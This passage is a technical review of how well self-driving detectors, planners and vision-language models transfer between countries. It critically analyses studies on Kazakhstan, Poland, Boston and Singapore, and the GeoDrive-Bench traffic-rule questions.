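To a camera 1.4 metres above the road, a kangaroo 30 metres away and half a metre off the ground would seem to be about 47 metres away. Volvo's calculation may have been more complicated. The planned system also included radar, which can measure distance directly, so it is unclear why the camera's error was so hard to correct.

The evidence is limited to one source. The BBC's *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos* gives the same account as the World Economic Forum, but both rely on what David Pickett, Volvo's technical manager in Australia, told the Australian broadcaster ABC. Pickett also said that the problem wouldn't delay driverless cars there.

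### Three detectors in Kazakhstan

Alimov and Meiramkhanov (2024), in *Domain Generalization in Autonomous Driving*, tested three detectors on dashcam images from Almaty without retraining them. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of detections that are correct) and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, RT-DETR scored 0.672, YOLO-NAS 0.526 and YOLOv8s 0.458. The researchers concluded that the move to Kazakhstan had reduced accuracy, but they didn't run the same detectors on comparable images from a familiar country. They had also deliberately chosen test images with difficult weather and light. The test covered only familiar categories (cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and pedestrians), so it didn't measure how the detectors handle new ones.

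RT-DETR scored 0.900 on one Almaty recording and 0.517 on another, so conditions such as weather, light and traffic may matter more than the country. The paper doesn't report scores by weather. Its abstract mentions heavy snowfall, but its description of the recordings lists only clear, rainy, foggy and cloudy conditions. Two of the five recordings have the same scores as two others to three decimal places. If those are duplicates, the average for RT-DETR falls to 0.648.

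To isolate the effect of place, the researchers would have needed images from Almaty and a familiar city in the same conditions, such as clear daylight or snow at night.

### Yellow warning signs in Poland

Road signs differ even within the European Union. Warning signs have a white background in Germany and a yellow one in Poland, and Sweden's general warning sign has a vertical line instead of an exclamation mark. The meaning stays the same, so this is an input shift. (Understanding a sign is a separate problem from finding it.)

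Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Cross-Country Data Acquisition Strategy for ADAS via Street-View Imagery*, trained a sign detector on German driving scenes. Its average precision (AP) was 55.2 in Germany and 49.4 in Poland, a drop of 5.8 points. Fine-tuning on all the available Polish training scenes raised the Polish score by 14.6 points to 64.0, more than twice the original drop.

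Collecting such scenes usually means driving around the country without knowing where the unfamiliar signs are. The team's method uses public street-view photographs to find them first:

1. For each possible location, download up to ten street-view images taken within 10 metres of it.
2. Ask a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and produces text, to describe every sign by eight attributes. These are its category, shape, border colour, background colour, symbol colour, symbol, text and language.
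3. Compare each sign with the signs in the German data, and count the attributes that differ from the closest match. A Polish sign that differs only in its yellow background scores 1.
4. Add up the scores of the different signs at each location, and rank the locations.
5. Record driving scenes at the highest-ranked locations and fine-tune the detector on them.

In the experiment, the team replaced the last round of driving with scenes from an existing dataset. With a quarter of the Polish scenes, the method reached an AP of 63.9, compared with 59.6 for a random quarter. Random selection needed half the scenes to reach 63.8. The results are somewhat noisy, since random selection did worse with three-quarters of the scenes (61.5) than with half. But the method also beat random selection in Sweden and France, by 5.4 and 7.6 points, so the Polish result is less likely to be luck.

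The team also tried ranking locations by how much the whole image differed from German scenes. In Poland, with a quarter of the data, this worked hardly better than choosing locations at random. One highly ranked photograph didn't show a traffic scene. Using sign descriptions also sometimes led to unhelpful choices, because a sign in the street-view image was hidden from the car or no longer there.

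Wu and colleagues estimated that analysing every road in Poland would cost about $8,600. This assumes one image every 20 metres along 429,800 kilometres of road, and 200 tokens (the fragments of text that providers charge for) per image, at $2 per million tokens. The token count looks too low, because the printed instructions to the model alone seem to exceed it. The estimate also leaves out storage and downloading. Even at several times the price, the analysis would probably be cheap compared with test drives across the whole country.

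## Driving models trained in Boston and tested in Singapore

End-to-end planners learn to choose a car's path from recordings of human drivers. The nuScenes dataset can be used to test how well this skill transfers between countries, because it contains similar amounts of driving from Boston, where people drive on the right, and Singapore, where they drive on the left. Naeinian and colleagues trained a planner on Boston alone and tested it in both cities. Its average path error was 0.60 metres in Boston and 5.86 metres in Singapore, and its collision rate rose from 0.32% to 6.19%. Other planners trained in Boston and tested in Singapore have had much smaller errors, so the cause of this tenfold rise in path error matters.

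### One planner with 19 encoders

Boston supplied 390 training scenes (about two hours of driving) and 77 test scenes, and Singapore supplied 310 training scenes and 73 test scenes. The planner, LAW, uses camera images to plan the car's path three seconds ahead, with a point every half second. During training it also learns to predict how its own internal features will change if the car follows the plan. The nuScenes tests were open-loop, so the path error is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path.

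The team changed only the planner's *encoder*, the part that turns images into features. LAW's standard encoder, a Swin Transformer, was first trained to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The alternatives used *self-supervised* learning, which needs no labels. I-JEPA trains an encoder to predict the features of hidden parts of an image, MAE to reconstruct the pixels of the hidden parts, and DINOv2 to produce similar features for different crops of the same image.

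Some of these encoders had learned from ImageNet and others from nuScenes. The team also varied the shape of the images (square or wide), and either froze the encoder or let it keep learning along with the planner. Altogether they tried 18 alternatives to the standard encoder, and compared them by an *error ratio*:

error ratio = error in the other city / error in the training city

These are the path errors in metres for four of the encoders:

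| Encoder | Boston to Boston | Boston to Singapore | Ratio | Singapore to Singapore | Singapore to Boston | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin (standard) | 0.60 | 5.86 | 9.77 | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes, wide images, frozen | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 2.50 | 3.50 | 1.40 |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes, square images, frozen | 0.61 | 4.05 | 6.64 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet, fine-tuned | 2.38 | 3.50 | 1.47 | 3.69 | 3.80 | 1.03 |

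With the standard encoder, moving from Singapore to Boston raised the error by a factor of only 1.28, compared with 9.77 for the reverse move. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because each ratio compares errors on two different test sets. The asymmetry is smaller but still large when both planners are tested in the same city. In Singapore, the Boston-trained planner's error was 6.7 times that of the local planner (5.86 against 0.87 metres). In Boston, the Singapore-trained planner's error was 1.9 times that of the local planner (1.11 against 0.60 metres).

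Other planners barely have this problem. *RoCA* reports results for VAD and SparseDrive without any special treatment. VAD's error was 1.25 metres from Boston to Singapore and 1.16 metres in reverse, and SparseDrive's was 0.90 and 1.01 metres. The scoring procedure was slightly different, but that is unlikely to explain a five- or sixfold difference. The error of 5.86 metres therefore reflects LAW with its standard encoder more than the difference between the two cities.

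### Left- and right-hand traffic

Naeinian and colleagues suggest that the planner trained in Boston did badly in Singapore because it had learned to drive on the right. That can't fully explain the asymmetry, since a planner trained in Singapore also has to switch sides of the road in Boston.

Driving models can drift toward the wrong side of the road when moved between countries. In the simulations in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, a model trained in Boston kept drifting to the right in Singapore, out of its lane, and crashed. Models trained in Singapore kept left in Boston, with similar results. The look of the streets can't have caused these errors, because the models receive a map and the positions of nearby vehicles instead of camera images.

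Much of the problem is the change in traffic rules. Cars drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore, so the same image of an empty, unmarked street requires a different path in each city. Most streets contain clues to the correct side, such as arrows on the road or the direction parked cars are facing. But a model trained in one city can fit its training data without learning what these clues mean, because the correct side never changes.

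Switching sides of the road also changes which turn crosses oncoming traffic, from the left turn in Boston to the right turn in Singapore. A planner that learned in Boston to be careful with left turns may be careful on the wrong turns in Singapore. In principle, an engineer could create left-hand traffic by mirroring the Boston recordings, but the lettering on signs would be backwards and the streets would still look like Boston.

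### The repair with a ratio of 1.20

The I-JEPA encoder trained on wide nuScenes images had the best result for the move to Singapore. Its error rose only from 0.79 to 0.95 metres, a ratio of 1.20, and its collision rate fell from 0.65% to 0.49%. Naeinian and colleagues present this as evidence that self-supervised learning on driving images makes planners more robust.

The Singapore results cast doubt on this. With the same encoder, the planner's error in Singapore was 2.50 metres when it was trained there and 0.95 metres when it was trained in Boston, although local training should normally help. The encoder can work in Singapore, because the error was only 0.61 metres when the planner trained on both cities. Something seems to have gone wrong when it trained on Singapore alone.

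With square images, the pattern reversed. The planner trained in Singapore had an error of 0.64 metres in Boston, close to the 0.61 metres of the planner trained there, but the planner trained in Boston had an error of 4.05 metres in Singapore. None of the 18 alternatives worked well in both directions.

The ratio of 1.20 was also the lowest of 18, and each result comes from a single training run, so luck may have played a part. It was probably not all luck, because the error in Singapore was still only 1.24 metres when the encoder for wide images kept learning during training. But the paper's appendix gives different errors for the frozen version when tested in the city where it was trained, 1.38 metres in Boston and 4.52 in Singapore. Some other home-city figures in the appendix are identical to the foreign-city ones, which suggests a copying mistake. If the Boston error were 1.38 metres,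 the ratio would be 0.69 instead of 1.20.

It is also unclear whether this was zero-shot transfer. The encoder was trained on nuScenes images before the planner was trained, and the paper doesn't mention excluding the Singapore images. If they were included, the encoder had already been trained on images of the city, though not on how people drove there. The error of 0.95 metres is also about what SparseDrive achieved in Singapore without any repair.

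A planner that is poor everywhere can also have a ratio close to 1. The DINOv2 encoder in the table has a ratio of 1.03 for the move from Singapore to Boston, but its error was 3.69 metres in Singapore and 3.80 in Boston, more than the width of many traffic lanes. A planner that ignored its cameras and always planned the same path would do about equally badly in any two cities with similar traffic. A low ratio is therefore convincing only if the error in the new city is also low, preferably close to that of a planner trained there.

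### Scores in four cities

The team also ran simulated tests on NAVSIM, which it calls closed-loop despite the fixed four-second plans. The score for each scene is:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, DAC whether it stays on drivable ground, EP how much progress it makes, TTC whether it keeps a safe time to collision, and C how comfortable the ride is. NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so a plan that takes the car off the road can score zero.

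These are the scores out of 100 for TransFuser, a planner that uses cameras and lidar, with its standard encoder:

| Trained on | Hours of training data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four cities | 100.3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
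| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |

The planner trained in Singapore had the lowest score of all when tested there, even though it was the only single-city planner that had learned to drive on the left. It had less than six hours of training data, which probably hurt its score more than training on the correct side of the road helped. The planner trained in Las Vegas had twelve times as much data and scored 45.3. The Singapore planner also scored higher in each of the other cities than in Singapore, so an error ratio would make it look as if it transferred very well.

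Naeinian and colleagues report a gain of up to 4% from self-supervised encoders for a planner without lidar, though some of the detailed scores imply slightly more. A Boston-trained planner without lidar averaged 54.0 in the other three cities with the standard encoder and 59.2 with a frozen MAE encoder pretrained on square nuScenes images. The gains were smaller and less consistent when the planner had lidar. A Singapore-trained planner with lidar averaged 48.9 in the other cities with the standard encoder but only 33.8 with the same MAE encoder. In these simulations, the benefit of self-supervised encoders looks much less impressive than the drop from 9.77 to 1.20.

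### Swapping activations between matched scenes

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, looked for where in a model the trouble starts, which changing the encoder and measuring the result doesn't reveal. They used three small vision-language models as planners: LFM2-VL, Qwen2-VL and PaliGemma2. Such a model splits its input into tokens, some for image patches and some for pieces of text, and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers a layer produces for each token are called *activations*.

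The team first had to make the models use the camera images. The models' original instructions included the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed, and the models relied on these numbers so heavily that replacing every image with plain grey hardly changed their errors. The team removed the numbers and supplied three successive images from the front camera instead. After retraining, grey images raised the error by 172% to 442%.

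They then located the shift as follows:

1. Pair each scene from Singapore with the Boston scene that is most similar in the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed. Use 100 of these pairs.
2. Run the model on both scenes and save the activations at one layer.
3. Run the Singapore scene again, but at that layer replace the activations of the image tokens with those from Boston. Leave the text tokens alone.
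4. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation, and measure how far the new path is from the original one, averaged over six points.
5. Average the result over the 100 pairs. Repeat this for every layer, and then do the same for the text tokens.

In LFM2-VL, which has 16 layers, swapping the image tokens mattered in the first two layers, and swapping the text tokens mattered in the next eight. Neither had much effect in the last six. Qwen2-VL showed a similar pattern, but in PaliGemma2 the image tokens mattered more in nearly every layer. The written instruction was the same in both cities, so any difference in the text tokens must have come from information they picked up from the images as they passed through the layers.

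The score measures how much a swap changes the path, whether or not the change is an improvement. Swapping activations between two Boston scenes would also change the path, and the score doesn't subtract this effect. The matching ignores the shape of the road, so a straight street in Singapore could be paired with a bend in Boston. A high score therefore identifies a layer that influences the path, but that layer may not be where the move to Singapore makes the driving worse. The method did pick out the same or nearly the same layers when the team repeated it with Pittsburgh and Miami.

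The repair treats the layers differently. Where the image tokens matter, training pushes the activations for Boston and Singapore towards the same distribution, using images from Singapore but no recorded paths. Where the text tokens matter, small sets of added weights learn from more Boston driving. The other layers stay frozen. These are the average errors in metres, with the Boston figures calculated from the gaps that Cui and colleagues report:

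| Model | Boston, before | Boston, after | Singapore, before | Singapore, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-VL | 1.96 | 1.10 | 4.51 | 4.25 |
| Qwen2-VL | 2.17 | 1.73 | 5.02 | 4.63 |
| PaliGemma2 | 1.82 | 1.85 | 4.45 | 4.19 |

The repair lowered the error in Singapore by 6% to 8%, a small improvement for a planner with an error of more than four metres. The gap between the cities grew for LFM2-VL and Qwen2-VL because their error fell further in Boston. Training added weights in every layer on more Boston driving brought LFM2-VL's error in Singapore down to 4.28 metres, and choosing the layers made it only two or three centimetres lower than that. For PaliGemma2, the advantage was 43 centimetres. For the move from Singapore to Boston, the team found no reliable advantage over training every layer.

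The method that produced the smallest gap also performed worst. It aligned the activations of the two cities without any further driving training, which reduced the gap for LFM2-VL to 1.65 metres but raised the error in Singapore to 9.66 metres. Like a ratio, a gap can shrink because the planner has become worse in Boston.

In their introduction, Cui and colleagues describe a planner whose error rises from 0.15 metres in Boston to 1.13 metres in Singapore. This doesn't match their main results, where the errors in Singapore are about four times as large. Neither set of figures can be compared with the 0.60 and 5.86 metres for LAW, because the planners differ in type and receive different images. One study also averages the error at six points along the path, while the other averages its results for one, two and three seconds.

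The data may differ too. Naeinian and colleagues count 467 Boston scenes in the standard training and validation sets combined, while the later study lists 700 scenes from Boston and 150 from Singapore. The standard training set has exactly 700 scenes and the validation set exactly 150, but both mix the two cities. The later study's description may simply be mistaken, but it leaves some doubt about how cleanly the team separated the cities.

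### The right path at the wrong speed

A planner that chose the wrong side of the road would end up several metres to the side of the human driver. Cui and colleagues measured this sideways error separately for LFM2-VL. Without repair, the model's average error in Singapore was 4.86 metres in this test, but after three seconds its path was only 0.96 metres to the side of the human's. Most of the error was therefore along the road. The planned path had roughly the right shape, but the car would have been too far ahead or behind. In one scene, the planned path covered 12.5 metres in three seconds, while the human driver covered 15.3.

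This weakness may come partly from the experiment's design. A real car measures its own speed, but the team had removed speed from the model's input. The model had to estimate it from three images, which it had learned to do on Boston's streets.

Speed may also explain much of LAW's error. With the standard encoder, LAW was 3.55 metres off in Singapore after one second, and a car in normal traffic doesn't move that far sideways in a second. This is only an inference, because the published results don't separate forward and sideways error.

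The distinction matters for safety because the path error for a five-metre miss is the same whatever the direction. A plan that puts the car five metres behind the human driver's position may only annoy the people following it. Five metres ahead could mean driving into the car in front, and five metres to the side could mean driving into oncoming traffic.

### What each remedy needs from the new city

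The most straightforward remedy is to train the model further on many recordings of local driving. *COTTA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) did this with QCNet, a model that predicts where other road users will go. QCNet had learned from American recordings, and *COTTA* tested it on vehicles in Daejeon and Sejong in South Korea, where people also drive on the right. QCNet proposes several paths for each vehicle, and the score counts only the best one.

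| Training | Average error (m) | Error at the end (m) |
|---|---|---|
| American data only | 0.767 | 1.460 |
| Korean data only | 0.540 | 2.720 |
| American, then Korean data | 0.205 | 0.721 |
| The same, with the encoder frozen | 0.182 | 0.444 |

Fine-tuning on Korean data reduced the average error by about three-quarters, and it worked best when the encoder kept what it had learned from American data. Training from scratch on Korean data alone worked much worse, so the American training was useful in Korea.

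It is less clear how much of the original error came from Korean driving. Park and colleagues give no American score on the same measure. The task format also changed, since QCNet had learned to predict the next six seconds from five seconds of observation, and the Korean data provide only two. The two recording vehicles followed fixed routes, so some test scenes may come from streets that appear in the training data.

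*RoCA* needs less local data. It stores typical driving situations in groups, each situation paired with a path from a recording. For a new scene, it finds the most suitable group and combines the stored paths according to how closely their situations resemble the scene:

predicted path = average path of the group + Σ weight × (stored path − average path)

If nothing in the group is very similar, the method assigns high uncertainty to its prediction. These predictions then provide an extra training signal for an ordinary planner. The next table shows the results for SparseDrive, trained in Boston and tested in Singapore.

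| Data from Singapore | Training method | Path error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 0.904 | 0.174% |
| None | RoCA | 0.791 | 0.154% |
| Images without human paths | RoCA | 0.711 | 0.132% |
| 5% of the training data, with paths | RoCA | 0.673 | 0.135% |
| 15% of the training data, with paths | RoCA | 0.561 | 0.102% |
| All the training data, with paths | RoCA | 0.492 | 0.096% |
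| All the training data, with paths | Ordinary | 0.544 | 0.114% |

In the 5% and 15% rows, the method picked the scenes it was least certain about. With 15% of the data, it came close to ordinary fine-tuning on all of it, while ordinary fine-tuning on a random 15% reached only 0.823 metres. These are open-loop results, so they don't show whether the car would recover from its own mistakes.

Images without human paths are cheap to collect, and CityGen, a method from Qian and colleagues, uses them to change how the training data looks. It learns Boston's appearance from unlabelled video of the city, then generates new images of labelled Singapore scenes in that style. The lanes and vehicles stay where they were, so the old labels still fit.

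The team tested CityGen on CityTransfer-Bench, their benchmark for the move from Singapore to Boston. The planner's error was 1.045 metres after training only on Singapore and 0.871 metres after training on both cities. The difference was far larger for a model that labels an overhead map of the surroundings, which scored 43.5 out of 100 after training only on Singapore and 76.0 after training on both. Having less data may explain part of both differences, because the full training set has more than twice as many samples as Singapore alone.

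CityGen reduced the planning error to 0.984 metres and raised the map score to 50.8. Images generated in the style of Singapore instead gave a planning error of 1.169 metres, worse than with no generated images. The look of the target city therefore seems to matter. But the map score remained far below 76.0, so either appearance accounts for only part of the loss or CityGen doesn't reproduce it well.

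NOMAD, the method in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, needs only a map of the new city and some basic information about it. The model from Boston practises on Singapore's map among copies of itself. It earns a reward for reaching its goal without a collision and a penalty for straying too far from human driving.

In closed-loop tests in Singapore, the success rate rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on which stage of training the researchers used. A model that imitated 3,200 recorded scenarios from Singapore reached only 55%. After practising, the models kept to the correct side of the road. Their movements also became more realistic, scoring 0.76 to 0.77 on a scale where replays of human drives scored 0.81.

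This is the largest improvement of any remedy here. It is consistent with the closed-loop tests in German cities described earlier, where the planner that learned by trial and error coped better than the one that imitated drivers. However, NOMAD's models don't have to interpret camera images, and because the copies practise only with one another, they never encounter a driver with Singaporean habits. The researchers list differences in driving culture as an unsolved problem.

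A company could also try to prepare for new cities by collecting more varied data instead of just more data. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, tested this with a model that uses the positions and speeds of road users to predict how a traffic scene will develop. The model's *surprise* is the difference between the features it predicted and the features it then calculated from what actually happened. On scenes from Miami and Austin, average surprise was 0.273 for a model trained on 63,000 scenarios from nuPlan, and 0.228 for one trained on the same number of scenarios drawn from nuPlan and a second dataset, Argoverse 2. A model trained on 200,000 scenarios from Argoverse 2 alone scored 0.264.

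The experiment doesn't show that variety helps in an unseen city, because the mixed model's Argoverse 2 training data also come from Miami and Austin, where Jaiswal tested it. The nuPlan model wasn't trained on data from either city. The result for 200,000 scenarios comes from a single run in which training became unstable. Surprise is also an uncertain measure of driving ability. It compares each model's predictions with that model's own features, so a model can lower its surprise by learning features that omit hard-to-predict details. A better test would exclude Miami and Austin from all the training data and measure how well a planner drives there.

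## Testing whether driving models know local traffic rules

A planner's path error doesn't show whether the car broke a local rule or misjudged its speed. Researchers can test knowledge of the rules separately by asking questions about them, as *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (2025) did for American rules. *GeoDrive-Bench* extends this to 5,053 multiple-choice questions about scenes from China, India, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US. It tests vision-language models (VLMs), which some developers use as the basis of end-to-end driving systems. The questions never name the country, so a model has to infer it from clues such as signs and licence plates. Ignorance of local rules has already cost Tesla drivers in China money.

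### How the team made the questions

The images come from six public driving datasets, one for each country. The team listed 13 situations in which national rules, enforcement or road layouts differ, such as turning on red, entering a roundabout or stopping on a yellow box junction. It also compiled a handbook of 20 short sections for each country, based partly on Wikipedia. Most of the remaining work was automatic:

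1. Grounding DINO, the open-vocabulary detector mentioned earlier, searches the recordings for frames that contain relevant objects, such as a traffic light and a crosswalk.
2. A large VLM that knows the country and the rule discards frames that don't fit the situation.
3. The same model lists the facts that a traffic rule might depend on, such as the road layout, the signals and the positions of other road users.
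4. The software uses these facts and the handbook to write a question with four options. The wrong options include answers that would be right in other countries.
5. A checking model keeps the image and the question but swaps in the matching rule from each of the other five countries. If the right answer never changes, the question doesn't depend on place, and the team drops it.

The swap test and basic filtering reduced about 17,000 questions to 5,873. Anthropic's Claude then checked the answers, and people reviewed the borderline cases. On a sample, Claude agreed with human experts 91% of the time, so the final set probably still contains some wrong answers.

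The team's handbook is another possible source of errors. It lists turning left on red as generally legal in India, but the team's list of situations has it as illegal unless a sign or arrow allows it.

The questions fall into four groups. Perception questions cover things in the image, prediction questions cover what other road users will do, and planning questions cover what the car should do. Region questions cover a national rule that may be unrelated to the image.

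### One question, from image to answer

One of the region questions shows an ordinary street in Singapore and asks which kind of sign warns of a school or children ahead. There is no such sign in the image, which serves only to identify the country. The options cover all six countries:

| Option | Right answer in |
|---|---|
| Red-bordered triangle with children | India, Singapore, UK |
| Yellow triangle with black children | China |
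| Fluorescent yellow-green pentagon | US |
| Yellow diamond with black children | Japan |

The right answer for Singapore is the triangle. If the checking model swaps in the American rule, the right answer becomes the pentagon, so the question passes the swap test.

InternVL3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, inferred from the image that the scene was probably in Asia. It wrote that many Asian countries, including Singapore, use yellow warning signs, and chose the yellow diamond. It also chose the diamond for scenes from China, India, the UK and the US. The diamond is correct in Japan, so the model can get the Japanese version right without having learned anything specific about Japan.

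This example also shows a weakness of the swap test. A question passes if the answer changes in even one of the other five countries, so the same answer may be right in most of them. A model that always chose the triangle would be right in three of the six countries without looking at the image.

### Below chance in Japan

The team tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. These are their scores on perception questions, in percent:

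| Model | US | Japan | Japan, with the relevant rule supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 64.5 | 2.0 | 47.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 81.7 | 22.4 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.0 | 16.4 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.4 | 15.6 | 94.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 71.1 | 46.9 | 91.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 91.9 | 31.9 | 94.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.4 | 17.6 | 95.8 |

Random guessing among four options would score 25%. Qwen2.5-VL scored 16.4%, and four other models also scored below 25%. Over several hundred questions, a gap this large can't be due to bad luck. Something must have drawn the models towards wrong options, many of which are right in other countries.

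The most likely cause of the low scores is Japan's stop sign. Many of the Japanese questions are about road signs, and the country's stop sign is a red triangle pointing down, a shape that most countries use for "give way". A model that has learned the foreign meaning will get every question about this sign wrong, while one that guesses will get a quarter of them right. The team didn't publish how often the models chose each option, so this is an inference. This explanation may not apply to LLaVA, whose overall score barely changes when the image is removed. Its 2.0% score may come from the wording of the questions.

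The models do badly on some questions about Japan, but Qwen2.5-VL scored higher on planning questions about Japan (77.5%) than on those about the US (67.0%). The team points out that cautious answers, such as slowing down or giving way, are often right in any country.

### Supplying the rule

In other tests, the team asked the models to reason before answering, gave them the relevant section of the handbook, or removed the image. The table gives overall scores in percent for the four models the team also tested without images.

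| Model | Image only | Image and reasoning | Image and rule | Neither image nor rule | Rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.2 | 43.2 | 57.1 | 40.5 | 57.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 45.5 | 66.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0 | 57.4 | 77.2 | 48.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8 | 50.5 | 77.7 | 47.2 | 64.6 |

Without the image, three of the four models still scored between 45% and 49%. These scores are a better baseline than 25%, and compared with them, the image added only 12 to 15 points.

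All seven models scored higher overall when given the local rule. The team concludes that the models often see the relevant clue but don't know the rule. That is plausible, but the supplied text sometimes contains the answer. The Japanese handbook, for example, describes the stop sign as a red inverted triangle. All four models in the table did better with the rule alone than with the image alone, so much of the improvement probably comes from reading comprehension.

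Five of the seven models scored lower when the prompt told them to reason before answering by guessing the country, stating its rule and describing the scene. On planning questions about the UK, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 63.1% to 35.8%. This can happen because a model that starts by stating a false rule will then apply it, as the school-sign question shows. The 512-token limit on responses may also have cut off some answers.

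### Does a wrong rule mislead the models?

To test whether the models check a rule against the scene, the team replaced the relevant handbook section with an irrelevant one from the same country. InternVL3-8B's score fell from 88.3% to 62.7% on perception questions and from 61.2% to 39.8% on region questions. The team takes this as a sign that models rely on whatever rule they are given.

However, this comparison is with a model that had the right rule. With a wrong rule, InternVL3-8B scored about 57% overall, weighting the four groups by their share of the questions. That is four points below its score with no rule, and about the same as its score when it reasoned without a rule. Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B scored only one to three points lower with a wrong rule than with none. The irrelevant text therefore did little harm beyond taking away the help of the right rule.

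Giving a car in Munich the American rule for red lights would be a more dangerous mistake, because the rule would fit the scene but be wrong in Germany. The experiment didn't test this, because the wrong rules it used always came from the country where the car was driving.

The team also gave the models a country's entire handbook. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51.5% on planning questions, down from 83.3% when given only the relevant section, apparently because it had trouble finding the right passage. InternVL3-8B and Gemma3-12B did about as well as before.

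### Knowing the country but not the rule

A model can fail because it doesn't recognise the country or because it doesn't know the country's rules. To distinguish these, the team hand-sorted about 500 wrong answers from InternVL3-8B and a retrained version into four categories: misreading the image, mistaking the country, not knowing the local rule, and faulty reasoning. For InternVL3-8B, not knowing the local rule accounted for 84% of the sampled errors in Japan, 77% in India and 69% in China.

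In terms of the red-light example, the model often had the country, c, but the wrong P(legal | x, c). Simply telling it where it was would not have corrected those errors. The team never tried naming the country, although that would have been a cheap way to check. (Naming a country to a chatbot comes up again in the section on everyday norms.)

The 84% is a share of the errors, not of all the Japanese questions. It also depends on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. The team doesn't report whether different people sorted the errors the same way.

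### Training the rules into the model

The team's fix, DriveOPD, trains a model to answer as if it had the handbook. Two copies of the model act as teacher and student. Both see the image and the question, but only the teacher gets the handbook for the relevant country, with the country's name replaced by "this country". The student writes an answer. At each token, the method compares the probabilities the two copies give to every possible next token, and adjusts only the student, bringing its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

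The training minimises this quantity, averaged over the questions:

loss = KL( π(· | x, q, r) ‖ π(· | x, q) )

Here x is the image, q the question and r the country's rules. The first π stands for the teacher's probabilities and the second for the student's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities S are from the teacher's probabilities T:

KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(k) × ln( T(k) / S(k) )

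Suppose the school-sign question has only two possible answers. The teacher, which has read the handbook, gives the triangle a probability of 0.9 and the diamond 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.8), or about 1.15. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

After training, Qwen2.5-VL's overall score when no rule was supplied rose from 57.9% to 75.7%, and InternVL3-8B's rose from 61.0% to 77.3%. Qwen2.5-VL's score on Japanese perception questions rose from 16.4% to 97.2%, but its score on Japanese region questions hardly changed, from 26.7% to 28.1%.

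The team trained the models on all 5,053 test questions and their images, so these figures don't show that the models can answer new questions. The team argues that this isn't leakage in the usual sense, because the training never used the official answers. But the student model could have memorised the answers of the teacher model, which had the handbook on which the official answers are based.

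Each country's images come from a single dataset, with its own cameras and image quality. The students may therefore have learned to recognise the six datasets, rather than the countries, and to remember which answers go with each. Testing them on Japanese scenes from a different dataset would help to rule this out.

The results also don't show how a model would perform in a seventh country. A model can't learn an unusual Brazilian rule, for example, from these six handbooks. To cover Brazil, the team would have to write another handbook and retrain the model.

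### Prompt or training?

DriveOPD's results also point to a possible drawback of training rules into a model. The retrained Qwen2.5-VL scored 75.7% without a supplied rule but only 71.6% with the right one. On perception questions, it did about as well with an irrelevant rule (82.1%) as with the right one (81.3%). DriveOPD describes this as robustness to bad prompts. It could equally mean that the model now makes little use of the rules it is given, which would be a problem if a country changed its law. The retrained InternVL3-8B still gained slightly from the right rule, from 77.3% to 78.6%.

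Rules supplied in the prompt are easy to update, and a car can use satellite positioning to choose the right handbook. The difficulty is finding the passage relevant to the scene in time to use it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, had already tried this with a system called LLaDA. The system receives a plan, the local driver's handbook, a description of the scene and a description of anything unexpected. In one example, a driver from California plans to turn right on red in New York City, and someone honks. LLaDA then proceeds as follows:

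1. The language model GPT-4 turns the plan and the unexpected event into one or two keywords.
2. The system finds the paragraphs of the New York handbook that contain these keywords.
3. GPT-4 reads the paragraphs and revises the plan. The driver should wait, because the city prohibits turning on red unless a sign allows it.

To test LLaDA, the team took a planner trained on nuScenes driving data from Singapore and ran it on data from Boston. LLaDA's advice reduced the average path error from 0.63 to 0.62 metres and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. Differences this small are hardly evidence of a benefit. The planner was already doing well in Boston, and most ordinary driving doesn't depend on an unusual rule, so there was little room for improvement. The test was also open-loop, so it couldn't show whether the advice would have prevented an offence.

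The team also showed eight examples of LLaDA's advice to 24 people, three-quarters of them from the United States. They judged the advice to strictly follow local law in about 70% of their ratings, and to be very or extremely helpful in 83%. In a separate safety check, LLaDA made no dangerous suggestions in 200 examples, but these involved stop signs, red lights, heavy rain and pedestrians, where the safe action is much the same everywhere.

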